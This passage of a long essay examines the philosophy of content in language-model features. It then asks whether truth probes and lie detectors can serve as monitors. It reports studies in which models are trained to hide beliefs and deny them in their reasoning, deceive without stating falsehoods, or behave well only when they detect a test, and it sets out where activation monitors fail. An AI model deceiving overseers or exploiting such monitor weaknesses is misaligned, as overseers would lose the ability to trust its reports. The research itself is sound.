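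Ronge and colleagues tested selected examples, so their results don't show how common such features are. They also found that the effect of steering depends on its strength. Steering with a tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. A single failed correction is therefore weak evidence that there was no error, because stronger steering might have worked.

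### A test that varies the light

In daylight, "horse" and "horse or cow at night" both imply that the animal is a horse. In the dark, the second also allows a cow. Later layers that use the feature to mean "horse" should therefore treat it as equally strong evidence of a horse in any light, while layers that use it to mean "horse or cow at night" should treat it as weaker evidence in the dark.

To test this, researchers could choose images of animals too blurred to identify, some in daylight and some at night, and ask the image model whether the animal neighs or moos. For each image, they would set the horse feature to inactive or to a value it normally takes on horses, and leave the information about light unchanged. Suppose that horses and cows activate the feature equally often at night, and that the model gives even odds when the feature is inactive. The two readings might then predict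 these probabilities for "neighs":

| Horse feature | Light | If later layers use it as "horse" | If later layers use it as "horse or cow at night" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inactive | Day | 50% | 50% |
| Active | Day | 95% | 95% |
| Inactive | Night | 50% | 50% |
| Active | Night | 95% | 50% |

Write *ℓ* for the log-odds of "neighs", the natural logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of "moos". The difference between the feature's effect by day and its effect at night is

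$$\Delta = \big[\ell(\text{active, day}) - \ell(\text{inactive, day})\big] - \big[\ell(\text{active, night}) - \ell(\text{inactive, night})\big]$$

On these figures, Δ is 0 if later layers use the feature as "horse" and about 2.9 if they use it as "horse or cow at night".

A Δ near 0 would mean little if light never affected the model's answers, so researchers would first have to show that it affects answers to other questions about animals. They would also need to vary the strength of the intervention and check that changing the feature doesn't change probe readings of the light. Questions about horns, milk and riding would show whether the result holds beyond animal sounds.

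If Δ stays near 0 in these checks, researchers could apply Harding's correction to the original 20 cows at night. If this fixes the answers about sounds, horns and milk as well as the animal's name, the error probably occurs at or before the feature, not in the last step of choosing a name. On Millikan's and Papineau's theories, this would be good evidence that the feature misrepresents those cows as horses.

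Neander could still hold that the feature correctly represents a certain shape and that later layers infer too much from it. Those layers may fail to adjust for cows at night simply because the training data included so few of them. The test also wouldn't distinguish "horse" from "looks like a horse", because the two have the same consequences in these images.

Even a clear result would depend on people's judgment of which animals moo. A standard closer to the model's own would require the model to respond to its own mistakes. Researchers could show a video model a dark field, let it predict a horse, and then light the field to reveal a cow. They could check whether the horse feature switches off, and whether later layers rely on that feature less the next time the field goes dark. A model with fixed weights might adjust this way within one video, but it couldn't carry the change over to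 the next.

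## Are the states about the text, the world or the next output?

A video model receives an image of the cow when someone lights the field. A language model trained only on text never receives one, because it learns about animals only from what people have written. Suppose Gemma's horse feature affects the output and is sometimes wrong. It could be wrong about horses, about what a writer is describing, about the word "horse" or about which word comes next. Which activations count as errors depends on which of these the feature is about.

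The world, the text and the next output are links in one causal chain. For example, a driver sees a horse on a motorway, believes that a horse is loose, and posts a warning. Software splits the warning into tokens, the early layers process them, the horse feature becomes active, and later layers raise the score of "horses" as the next token. The distality problem, which earlier raised the possibility that an image feature is about pixels, is the problem of saying which link in such a chain a state is about.

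The disjunction problem concerns alternative causes at the same link in a causal chain. Either a horse or a cow at night can activate the image feature without the other. In the motorway example, the horse, the driver's belief and the warning are all present, and each led to the next. A theory could therefore establish that the feature is about horses and not cows without settling whether it is about horses or reports of horses.

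More data can help with the disjunction problem, since in the thousand-image example the better-scoring content depended on how many cows activated the feature. The distality problem is more stubborn. Write *H* for whether there is a horse, *B* for what the driver believes, *T* for the text and *F* for whether the feature is active. If each link affects later ones only through the link after it, then

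$$I(F;H) \leq I(F;B) \leq I(F;T)$$

Each step can lose information about the horse but can't add any, so the feature will never share more information with horses than with the text, however many ordinary warnings researchers collect. They need passages in which one of these steps fails. Suppose the feature is active on all three passages below.

| What the feature is about | A true report of a "mare" | A report that mistakes a cow for a "horse" | A recipe with "horseradish" |
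|---|---|---|---|
| The letters "horse" | Error | Correct | Correct |
| What the writer is describing | Correct | Correct | Error |
| A horse that is really there | Correct | Error | Error |

If the feature instead means that a horse word comes next, whether it is right depends on how each passage continues.

A lot of text about horses is fiction, and it would be odd to count every activation on *Black Beauty* as an error. So "a horse that is really there" is probably too strong a reading of the feature. But the feature could still refer to horses without implying that one is present, just as the word "horse" can.

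### The Vector Grounding Problem

In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad imagined trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads only to more Chinese characters, so the learner never finds out what any of them refers to. Harnad thought that computers that manipulate symbols were in the same position, and he called this the symbol grounding problem. Language models compute with lists of numbers, or vectors, but Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that they face a similar problem and can overcome it. They distinguish five things that people call grounding:

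- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it refers to, such as horses.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects it to representations from the senses and from movement, such as the sight of a horse or the feel of riding.
- Relational grounding connects it to other words, such as "animal" and "saddle".
- Communicative grounding is the process by which people in a conversation settle on a shared use of a word.
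- Epistemic grounding connects it to stored information, such as a database entry about horses.

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to further representations. They apply this objection to Harnad's own solution, which was to connect symbols to the senses, because a mental image of a horse also needs something that makes it about horses. They allow an exception for words such as "and", whose meaning may consist entirely in the inferences people draw with them.

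*The Vector Grounding Problem* (revised version, 2026) gives two conditions for referential grounding. A model's state must have a suitable causal and informational relation to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given the state the function of carrying that information. The conditions combine an informational theory with a teleosemantic one.

Text gives a model an indirect causal relation to horses, because people who have dealt with horses wrote much of the text about them. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that most people have never been near enriched uranium, but their thoughts about it still refer to it. Word order can also reflect the world, as when "Veni, vidi, vici" lists events in the order they happened. A model depends on people for its connection to horses, but that is different from depending on someone to interpret its states.

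*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Coelho Mollo and Millière don't claim that language models understand. For interpretability, referential grounding would at least provide a standard of error, because if the horse feature refers to horses, facts about horses can make the model's use of it wrong.

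### What fine-tuning selects for

The selection condition is harder to meet. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function, which is to predict the next token, from the ultimate functions it may serve by doing so, such as describing the world accurately. They argue mainly that preference tuning provides ultimate functions. In preference tuning, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train the model to favour the ones people prefer. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a second model to predict people's preferences, then reward the language model for answers the second model scores highly.

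Their example uses a simpler method, direct preference optimisation, with raters who judge only factual accuracy. Let *x* be a question, *y*⁺ the preferred answer and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Write π for the probability that the model gives an answer now and π₀ for the probability before preference tuning. The loss on one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_0(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

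Here σ converts any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how far training lets the model drift from its starting point. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer towards the preferred one. Suppose the preferred answer is "Horses sometimes lie down to sleep" and the rejected one is "Horses sleep only standing up". States that carry the right information about horses help the model favour the first answer, so training preserves or strengthens them. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that such states have the function of tracking facts about the world, even if the model makes mistakes.

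Grindrod objected in 2024 that it would be odd if a fairly marginal procedure like preference tuning determined whether a model has intentionality, since models are already impressive without it. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a simple animal can have meaningful states and that a complex system can produce impressive output without having any. That seems right, but preference tuning still can't explain the content of every feature. Google DeepMind released Gemma-2-2B both without preference tuning and as a tuned chat version, and the horse feature in the untuned model can't get its content from raters.

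Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, raises a different problem. Suppose a model is already optimal, so fine-tuning leaves every weight as it was. On Coelho Mollo and Millière's view, the tuned model would refer to things and the original would not, although the two are identical. They can accept this, because they also deny that a randomly generated duplicate of a trained model refers to anything. They could add that fine-tuning would have corrected any harmful change in the weights, so it helped to keep the weights as they are. But their view implies that a researcher comparing the two models would find no difference between a state that refers and one that doesn't.

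### What pre-training selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue tentatively that pre-training, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, can sometimes be enough to make its internal states about the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model needs fewer parameters to work out the situation behind a passage than to memorise every possible wording. Training therefore favours states that track the hidden causes of text. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite Othello-GPT's internal representation of the board as an example, and they expect the argument to apply mainly in limited domains such as games.

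The need to predict text efficiently doesn't determine whether a model tracks the world or the writer's beliefs about it. If a driver warning others about a cow has mistaken it for a horse, the rest of the warning will mention a horse, so a model that tracks the driver's belief will predict the text better than one that tracks the animal. When writers are usually right, the two strategies give almost the same predictions, so pre-training may do little to favor one over the other.

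Othello avoids this difficulty because the moves don't depend on anyone's mistaken beliefs about the board. But a list of moves determines the board, and a computer generated Othello-GPT's training games at random, so there was never a physical board to refer to. The result shows that predicting text can produce a state that tracks something the text doesn't mention. It is much weaker evidence that such a state can refer to something beyond what the text determines.

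Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can give states a temporary function without changing any weights. In a 2022 experiment, Patel and Pavlick gave models examples that paired colour words with numerical colour codes, then asked for the code for a new word. Whether a code for cyan is right depends on what colour cyan is. But the examples may only activate an ability that training had already produced, so it is less clear that anything selects the model's states in this case.

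### Borrowed histories

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, applies the teleosemantic standard and reaches a different conclusion. It argues that features in pre-trained models represent how often words appear together, and that fine-tuning shifts them towards representing human beliefs. It also argues that a system can understand things without representing the world directly.

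The claim about statistics seems more plausible for weights than for activations. A model's weights may well store the fact that "horse" often appears near "saddle". But that fact is about a whole body of text, whereas a feature is active on some passages and not others. When the horse feature is active, it more plausibly represents something about the current passage, such as that horse words are likely in it. This is still about text, so the paper's broader challenge remains.

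Its claim about beliefs is stronger. Facts about horses can affect the preference-tuning loss only through which answer the raters prefer. Suppose raters compare 1,000 pairs of answers about horses, each with one true answer and one false. They prefer the true answer in 950 pairs, but in the other 50 they prefer the false one because they share a few misconceptions, such as that horses never lie down. A state that tracks the truth would match their choice in 950 pairs, while a state that tracks what people believe about horses would match it in all 1,000, so training would favour the second.

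This result depends on the misconceptions being predictable. If the 50 wrong choices were random, no state could track them, and truth would predict the ratings as well as anything could. So fine-tuning may favour states about what people believe in subjects where people make the same mistakes, and states about what is true in subjects where their mistakes have no pattern.

Neander's rule for the frog does not extend easily to a model trained on raters' approval. She treats responding to light as only a means of responding to the thing that reflects it, and one could argue that tracking raters' beliefs was likewise only a means of tracking facts. But responding to light fed frogs only when a fly was there, whereas a rater's approval changes the weights even when the answer is false. Developers may have wanted that approval only as a guide to the truth, but if their wishes determine the content,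 the content is partly derived.

Cojocariu (2023), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, doubts that the selection language models undergo can ground reference. A frog whose detector responds to shadows goes hungry, whereas language models are selected for producing adequate language, and only the raters have contact with the world in this process. Cojocariu therefore calls the model's connection to the world borrowed. A cat stalking a mouse is already connected to the mouse without any words, and a child is familiar with cats before learning the word "cat". Cojocariu holds that grounding consists in this contact. On this view, no test conducted entirely in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that is only very good with words.

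Selection through human judgment can't be the whole problem, however. Farmers bred sheepdogs by keeping the dogs whose herding they approved of, yet a sheepdog's perception of a sheep is surely about the sheep. The important difference from a model seems to be that the dog can see sheep and the farmer can watch both dog and sheep. If so, Cojocariu's objection depends less on who selects than on whether contact through other people's testimony is enough to make a state about something, and the example of uranium suggests that for people it sometimes is. Cojocariu could answer that people who learn about uranium from others already have thoughts grounded in their own experience, while a model has no such experience to start from.

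### Tasks that the world checks

Some training involves less human judgment. A model writes a program, a computer runs it on test inputs, and the model receives a reward if the results are right. Suppose the model writes 1,000 programs to calculate the average of a list. All of them look right to a reviewer, but 100 divide by zero and crash when the list is empty. If reviewers decide the reward, a state that tracks whether a program looks right predicts the reward every time. If the tests include an empty list, that state predicts the reward correctly for only 900 programs, and training will favour a state that also tracks what happens when the list is empty.

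This reward doesn't depend on anyone's belief about the program, so the ICML paper's argument about human beliefs has less force here. But people wrote the tests. If no test includes an empty list, the 100 faulty programs earn the same reward as the rest, and the state may come to track only whether a program passes the tests. The distality problem therefore remains, with the tests in place of the raters. Learning to predict when a program crashes also gives a model new contact only with the behaviour of a computer, not with horses.

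Adding a camera or a body to a model isn't enough to make its states about the world. Training rewards CLIP only for matching images with captions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière doubt that this gives its states the function of tracking anything beyond those matches. In a post for the Brains Blog, they contrast such systems with newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which have contact with more of the world and learn from combinations of images, language and movements. Training preserves some of these models' states because the states help to choose actions that succeed.

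A commenter on the post asked how this differs from tuning an ordinary controller, which engineers also adjust until it guides behaviour successfully. A teleosemanticist could accept that an oven's controller represents temperature in a minimal way. The post itself raises two more difficulties. When an agent combines a language model with a memory and tools, it is unclear which of these has the content. The contents may also not match human concepts, because a model could track whatever helps it earn rewards. In that case, neither "horse" nor "what people believe about horses" would be quite the right label.

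### Reference without selection

Some theories of reference don't require a history of selection. On a view associated with Saul Kripke, people give someone a name, others pick it up from them, and the name still refers to the same person as it spreads. Someone who knows nothing about Aristotle except his name can still ask who Aristotle was. Mandelkern and Linzen argued in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2024) that models may inherit reference in a similar way, because they learn words from a community whose words already refer. Gemma's word "horse" could then refer to horses without any preference tuning.

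Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, reply that words also need a speaker's intentions to have meaning. Suppose Sita sees a cricket bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for a flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." They think most people would call her statement false, even though it would be true if "bat" meant a cricket bat. They conclude that her intention determined what the word meant. They argue that a model has no such intentions, so nothing determines which kind of bat it means. They extend the argument to unambiguous words, because any word could have had a different meaning and a speaker's intentions help determine which conventions apply.

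Internal features might play part of the role of an intention. Suppose animal features are active when a model writes "bat", and replacing them with sports features makes the next sentence about cricket instead of wings. Something inside the model would then distinguish the two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could deny that this is an intention. Moreover, the features could settle the meaning of "bat" only if they were themselves about animals and sport, and that content would have to come from somewhere else.

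Inheritance is also a theory about words, and no community uses direction 8575 as a word. The feature might inherit its reference from the words that activate it, but that would still leave the distality problem of explaining why it refers to horses, as those words do, instead of representing the words themselves.

Piantadosi and Hill (2022) base meaning on conceptual role, which is the part a state plays among other states. Gemma's horse state might get its role from leading to states for riding, hooves and animals. Unlike a structural theory, this account doesn't require these relations to match relations among things in the world. Piantadosi and Hill point out that many meaningful words have no obvious referent. Researchers could study conceptual role by tracing which features activate which others, without knowing anything about a model's history.

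But conceptual role does little to show that the state is about horses. If another planet had animals that looked and behaved just like horses, a model trained on that planet's text could have a state with the same role. Coelho Mollo and Millière would class conceptual role as relational grounding, which connects a system's states only to one another.

Søgaard suggests that a model's internal structure may fix what colour words refer to, while external chains of communication better explain what proper names refer to. As evidence that the internal structure isn't specific to one language, he cites methods that build bilingual dictionaries by matching the arrangement of words in two languages, without translated examples. He calls the result weak referential semantics because the match is with another representation of the world, not with the world itself.

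### Describing and directing

The horse feature also has effects, and its content might concern those instead of its causes. Elizabeth Anscombe gave the example of a shopping list, which can be a set of instructions for a shopper or a record of what the shopper has bought. When the list and the basket don't match, the mistake is in the list if it is a record, and in what the shopper bought if it is a set of instructions. Philosophers call the content of the record descriptive and the content of the instructions directive.

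In 1995, Ruth Millikan argued that many simple representations both describe the world and direct action. She called them pushmi-pullyu representations, after a two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. A beaver's splash, for example, warns other beavers of danger and directs them to dive. On Millikan's theory, the directive content of a representation is what its consumer, meaning whatever uses the representation, is supposed to bring about.

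Gemma's horse feature could have both descriptive and instructional content. If its content is descriptive, activity on a passage about cows is an error. If its content is an instruction to write a horse word and the model writes "the" instead, the feature isn't false, though the later layers haven't carried out the instruction.

Training affects which reading is more plausible. In pre-training, developers compare the model's prediction with the token that came next, so a state that raises the score of "horse" is right or wrong about text that already exists. On a teleosemantic theory, this supports a content such as "a horse word comes next". When the model generates text, software uses the same scores to choose a word and adds it to the passage, so the prediction helps to make itself true. Reinforcement learning evaluates what the model has written, so it can preserve a state because of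 what the state brings about, which makes a directive content more plausible.

### Labels for causes and labels for effects

Automated labels usually describe only what activates a feature. In 2025, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov separated input features, which mainly capture patterns in the text a model receives, from output features, which have an understandable effect on the text it produces. They scored each sparse-autoencoder feature on both measures and found that few features scored highly on both. Steering worked two to three times better once they had removed the features with low output scores. This shows that what activates a feature is a poor guide to what the feature will do. It doesn't show that most features lack directive content, because a feature may act through later features and have no clear direct effect on the next word.

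Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) found that labels based on the texts that activate a feature often failed to describe what happened when they strengthened that feature. They proposed labeling a feature by its output, using either the tokens whose scores rise most when researchers strengthen it or the tokens that its direction promotes directly. These labels described a feature's effects better, but combining them with input-based labels gave the best results overall. The output-based labels also helped to find texts that activated features that had seemed permanently inactive.

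Neuronpedia lists one GPT-2 feature under mentions of the word "Horse", and the feature promotes the names of other animals. A label could describe its input ("the word Horse") or its output ("names of animals"). These labels needn't conflict, since the feature could both indicate that "Horse" has just appeared in a list and make the model more likely to name another animal. Choosing only one label would miss part of how the model uses the feature.

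Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of poetry about a man who saw a carrot and had to "grab it", and the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" were already active at the end of the first line. When the researchers suppressed them, the model ended the second line with "habit" instead. The features also influenced the words leading up to the rhyme.

Most of these features were ordinary ones that are also active when the model reads the planned word. A label for the rabbit feature based on the texts that activate it would probably just be "rabbits". If the feature's content is purely descriptive, its activity at the end of the first line looks like an error, because nothing in the text so far mentions a rabbit. If the feature has directive content there, it is part of a plan that succeeds when the next line ends in "rabbit". Millikan suggested that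 human intentions are also pushmi-pullyu representations, because they both direct a person's actions and describe a future the person can plan around. The rabbit features seem similar, since the model wrote the middle of the line to suit the ending.

Feature labels could show whether an activation relates to the existing text or to upcoming output if researchers recorded where it occurred. The surrounding text is a good guide to the rabbit feature's content when the feature is active on the word "rabbit" in a user's message. If it is active just before the model starts a line, researchers also need to know what the model writes next and whether suppressing the feature changes it.

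## What must be known about a feature before a monitor built on it can be trusted?

A wrong label on a rabbit feature does little harm, but the label matters more when a company relies on a monitor built on the feature. A monitor is a program that reads a model's activations while the model runs and raises an alarm when they match some pattern. Safety researchers would especially like one that detects when a model writes something it takes to be false. Asking the model is less reliable, because a model that lies about its work can also lie about having lied. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, add that a model may answer questions about its beliefs without using any internal record of them, since training only requires a reasonable answer.

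### Truth probes and the word "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested two early methods for reading a model's beliefs from its activations. One came from Azaria and Mitchell, who trained probes on statements known to be true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "The hyena has a freshwater habitat". Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt these probes for LLaMA 30B, an early language model from Meta, and tested each probe on a topic left out of its training. On scientific facts, probes at three late layers were right 81% to 83% of the time.

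They then negated some of the statements, so that "The earth orbits the sun" became "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes did worse than a coin toss. Training new probes on the original facts and on 550 negated statements about companies helped only a little.

| Layer of LLaMA 30B | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after the extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |
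| 56 | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |

A probe that tracked truth would score about as well on negated statements as on the originals. One that ignored "not" would give each negated statement the same answer as its original, so it would be wrong wherever it had been right and score about 17% to 19%. The actual scores fall between these, which suggests the probes were tracking something that "not" affects but doesn't reliably reverse.

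The other method, which Burns and colleagues published in 2022, needs no truth labels. It looks for a direction in activation space that gives a statement and its negation opposite values. If *p*(*s*) is the probability the probe assigns to statement *s*, the main requirement is that *p*(*s*) + *p*(not *s*) = 1. But a probe that measured falsehood would meet this requirement too:

$$\big(1-p(s)\big) + \big(1-p(\text{not } s)\big) = 2 - 1 = 1$$

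Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that a probe that measured whether most Westerners believe a statement might do so too. They report that this method was also unreliable on sentences with negations.

Marks and Tegmark (2023) suggested in *The Geometry of Truth* that such probes might instead be tracking how closely the terms in a sentence are associated. A sentence that links closely associated terms, such as "Beijing" and "China", is usually true if it doesn't contain "not", as with "Beijing is in China", but "Beijing is not in China" links the same terms and is false.

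A simplified model shows how this could mislead a probe. Let *T* be +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one, and let *C* be +1 if the sentence links closely associated things and −1 if it doesn't. Suppose the activation *h* stores these along two perpendicular directions of length 1, *t* and *c*, with strengths α and β:

$$h = \alpha T\,t + \beta C\,c$$

One simple probe uses the average activation on true sentences minus the average on false ones. In sentences without "not", *C* equals *T*, so this difference is θ = 2α*t* + 2β*c*. A true sentence with "not" has *T* = 1 and *C* = −1, and its score is

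$$\theta \cdot h = 2\alpha^2 - 2\beta^2$$

If the model stores association more strongly than truth, the score is negative and the probe classifies a true sentence as false. Adding an equal number of negated sentences to the training data cancels the association terms, leaving θ = 2α*t*. The probe then works if the model has a truth direction.

Marks and Tegmark found evidence that larger models represent truth in a way that is shared across different kinds of statements. They gave Meta's LLaMA-2 models simple statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers. In the 13-billion-parameter model, true and false statements that one number is larger than another separated along one direction, while statements that one number is smaller separated along the opposite direction. In the 70-billion-parameter model, both kinds separated along the same direction. Changing the activations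 also made models treat false statements as true and true statements as false, which is evidence that the models use these states, not only that truth can be decoded from them.

The probability of the text could not explain all of this. The most probable country after "The city of Paris is not in" is France, which makes the sentence false. In the largest model, the correlation between truth and probability was 0.85 for plain statements about cities but −0.63 for negated ones.

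Later work gave a more complicated account but did not revisit the original failure. Bürger and colleagues found two directions, one that tracks truth generally and one whose relation to truth reverses when a sentence contains "not". *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) proposed that success on negated sentences depends more on the model than on the probe. However, it counted a probe as successful if the probe ranked a random true statement above a random false one more than half the time, so a successful probe could still be nearly useless as a monitor.

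### From prompted lies to trained ones

A lie detector also has to work on what a model writes for itself. A liar has to believe the statement is false, so a model trained to say the sky is green isn't necessarily lying. It might have come to believe the claim, or it might repeat it by reflex. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) examined seven existing families of models that researchers had trained to hide something. It found limited evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about, which makes earlier results, good or bad, hard to interpret.

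Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute therefore trained 13 models of their own. One type has a hidden belief that the user is female. When asked to translate the user's account of a trip to the bakery into French, it uses feminine word endings. When asked whether it knows the user's gender, it answers that it has no information. But in its chain of thought, the reasoning it produces before answering, it writes that it knows the gender and should deny knowing it. Because a model could learn to write such reasoning without being guided by it, the researchers also gave the models unfamiliar tasks in which the hidden belief would be relevant. The gender models built on one base model acted on the belief in 60% of these cases, and those built on the other did so in 78%.

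They compared three detectors on these trained lies and on lies that models were prompted to tell. The figures below are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Chance is 0.50.

| What the detector uses | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|
| Activations during the answer | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Activations when the model is asked "did you lie?" | 0.81 | 0.65 |
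| Yes-or-no answers to 50 unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |

In a comparison of 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the detectors did better on prompted lies when the models were more capable. Nobody knows whether the same is true of trained lies.

Part of the drop seems to come from the detectors' alarm thresholds. For the probe in the first row, a randomly chosen trained lie still scored higher than a randomly chosen honest answer about 75% of the time, down from 91% for prompted lies, so the activations still carried some information. But Cooney and colleagues had set the threshold so that 1% of ordinary chat answers would exceed it, and this threshold no longer separated lies from honest answers. If the false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, a balanced accuracy of 0.52 would mean that the probe caught only 5% of lies.

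Another language model that read the chain of thought did best on trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82. The comparison partly favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had used the same chains of thought to check that the models were lying. They acknowledge that testing lie detectors is also circular in a more general way. Researchers already need some way of detecting a lie to show that a model believes the opposite of what it says, so they can only test detectors on lies that are detectable in at least one setting.

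Role-play makes it less clear what a detector should detect. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, collected 8,916 responses from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict reality, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the eight probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods reliably, especially when the true and false answers came from the same character. This comparison is stricter because a probe can't succeed just by recognising the character. A probe that detected only conspiracy theorists would be right every time if they gave all the false answers and an ordinary assistant gave all the true ones, but it would do no better than chance at separating true from false answers given by the same conspiracy theorist.

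Whether these probes failed depends on what the states they read are about. If a state is about the facts, it was wrong when it marked the character's false claims as true, but if it is about what the current character believes, it may have been right. The model also might not have been lying, since it may adopt the character's view for the length of the conversation.

Even a probe that perfectly distinguished true statements from false ones would miss some deception. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that some models reliably deceive without saying anything false. Suppose a buyer asks a seller's chatbot whether a horse has ever been lame, and it replies that a vet passed the horse as fit last week. If that is true but the horse was lame all winter, the reply is misleading, yet it contains no false statement for the probe to detect.

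### Standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for deciding whether an internal state works like a belief. Each is a matter of degree.

- Accuracy: the state should mostly be right about things the model can be expected to know.
- Coherence: it should treat statements with the same meaning alike, reverse when "not" reverses the meaning, and work for combinations of statements.
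- Uniformity: the same method of reading it should work for cities, numbers and other subjects.
- Use: the model should rely on it, in the way one relies on a belief, to work out what to write.

Accuracy matters because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well. But researchers can test accuracy only on settled questions, where true statements are usually also easy to check online and accepted by scientists. They can test coherence without knowing the answers. Nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent state shouldn't mark both "even" and "odd" as true.

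Uniformity is partly a practical requirement. A model might track truth differently for each subject, but then researchers couldn't use what they learned from settled questions to work out what the model represents as true on unsettled ones. Marks and Tegmark found separate directions for some plain and negated statements, which is weak evidence against uniformity.

Herrmann and Levinstein illustrate use with a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. It chooses the umbrella. If researchers push its internal state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and it chooses the newspaper instead, that is evidence it was using the state as a belief. Testing use more widely is difficult because true beliefs help a deceptive model as much as an honest one.

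The four standards narrow down what a state is about but don't settle it. A state that tracked agreement with reference books, rather than truth, could meet all four on every question researchers can check. The two would differ only where the books are wrong, and researchers would probably mislabel those statements.

Herrmann and Levinstein also think they don't need Harding's requirement that a state be able to misrepresent, because any state that marks statements as true or false can mark one wrongly. But the requirement is redundant only once it is established that the marks are about truth. If they are about close association, marking "Paris is not in France" positively isn't an error, since Paris and France are closely associated.

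A model might also have attitudes other than belief. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Chalmers, 2025) argues that researchers need to identify propositional attitudes, such as believing, wanting or supposing something to be the case. Finding active concepts isn't enough, because if features for "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing an instruction to kill humans or an instruction not to. Even identifying the complete proposition doesn't determine the attitude, since a model that represents the proposition that a war has started might believe it or be trying to make it true.

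Chalmers's long-term aim is "thought logging", a running record of a system's most relevant attitudes. He allows these to be much simpler than human beliefs and desires. A thermostat could count as representing that the temperature is 60 degrees and having the goal of reaching 70, whether or not it has a mind. This lets people who build monitors avoid arguments about machine minds.

His distinction between active and inactive attitudes complicates monitoring. Someone asleep still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief is inactive. In a network, inactive attitudes would be in the weights, and active ones in the activations. A monitor that reads only activations could therefore detect nothing either because the model has no harmful goal or because it has one that the current conversation hasn't activated.

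### Whether behaviour should come first

In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that readings of this kind are too fragile to tell us whether to trust a model. Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A traveller with a flight to catch may accept that the drive to the airport takes two hours, and plan accordingly, while believing that it takes one. Like beliefs, acceptances guide action, must be fairly coherent and cover many subjects. A state could therefore do well on all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's standards without being a belief.

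Friedman and Duede would tell beliefs from acceptances by watching how they change with circumstances. Both respond to evidence, but acceptances also vary with what is at stake. The traveller would plan for an hour if missing the flight didn't matter. They argue that current probes can't make this distinction, and working out what data a probe would need to make it is a research project in itself.

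They recommend studying behaviour across conversations with different prompts, tools and histories. For example, Geng and colleagues (2025) asked models for their views on issues such as banning single-use plastics, and had them choose between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models debated or read about the subject, both their stated views and their choices shifted. A company that knows this can watch for long, persuasive conversations without deciding whether the model believes anything.

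Friedman and Duede also want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. Negated sentences were a severe test for the early truth probes, because a probe that only tracked associations between words would probably fail on them.

Defenders of internal evidence can reply with Grzankowski's (2024) argument, in *Real sparks of artificial intelligence and the importance of inner interpretability*, that researchers have to look inside a system because intelligence depends on how it reaches its answers. When a child passes a psychological test, we have good reason to think that the child's brain works roughly as an adult's does. We lack that background knowledge about language models, which have also been trained on enough text to imitate people in many ways. Grzankowski compares them to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended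 cues from the people around it.

Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic, supports both those who think behavioural evidence can be enough and those who don't. As Grzankowski says, his right answers alone didn't show how he reached them. But investigators exposed him without looking inside him. They had people who didn't know the answer ask the question, and he failed.

The case for internal evidence is stronger when a model might recognise the test. Friedman and Duede accept that good behaviour in one setting doesn't guarantee it in another, a problem truth probes share. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test could pass every behavioural test it recognised. An internal state might reveal this, but researchers would still need to examine that state in varied situations to find out what it tracks.

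The two kinds of evidence can also be combined in one experiment. Researchers could hold the evidence for a claim fixed, change how much depends on it, and see whether a truth probe's reading changes. They could then hold the stakes fixed and change the evidence. If the reading changed with the evidence but not with the stakes, that would favour interpreting it as belief rather than acceptance. Friedman and Duede could accept this experiment, since they reject only the idea that internal methods are enough or even the largest part of the answer.

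### Trust without aboutness

A company could trust a monitor the way people trust a smoke alarm, even though the alarm's response to smoke has no content of its own. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that people can sometimes trust an AI system without looking inside it, for instance if it reliably estimates its own uncertainty.

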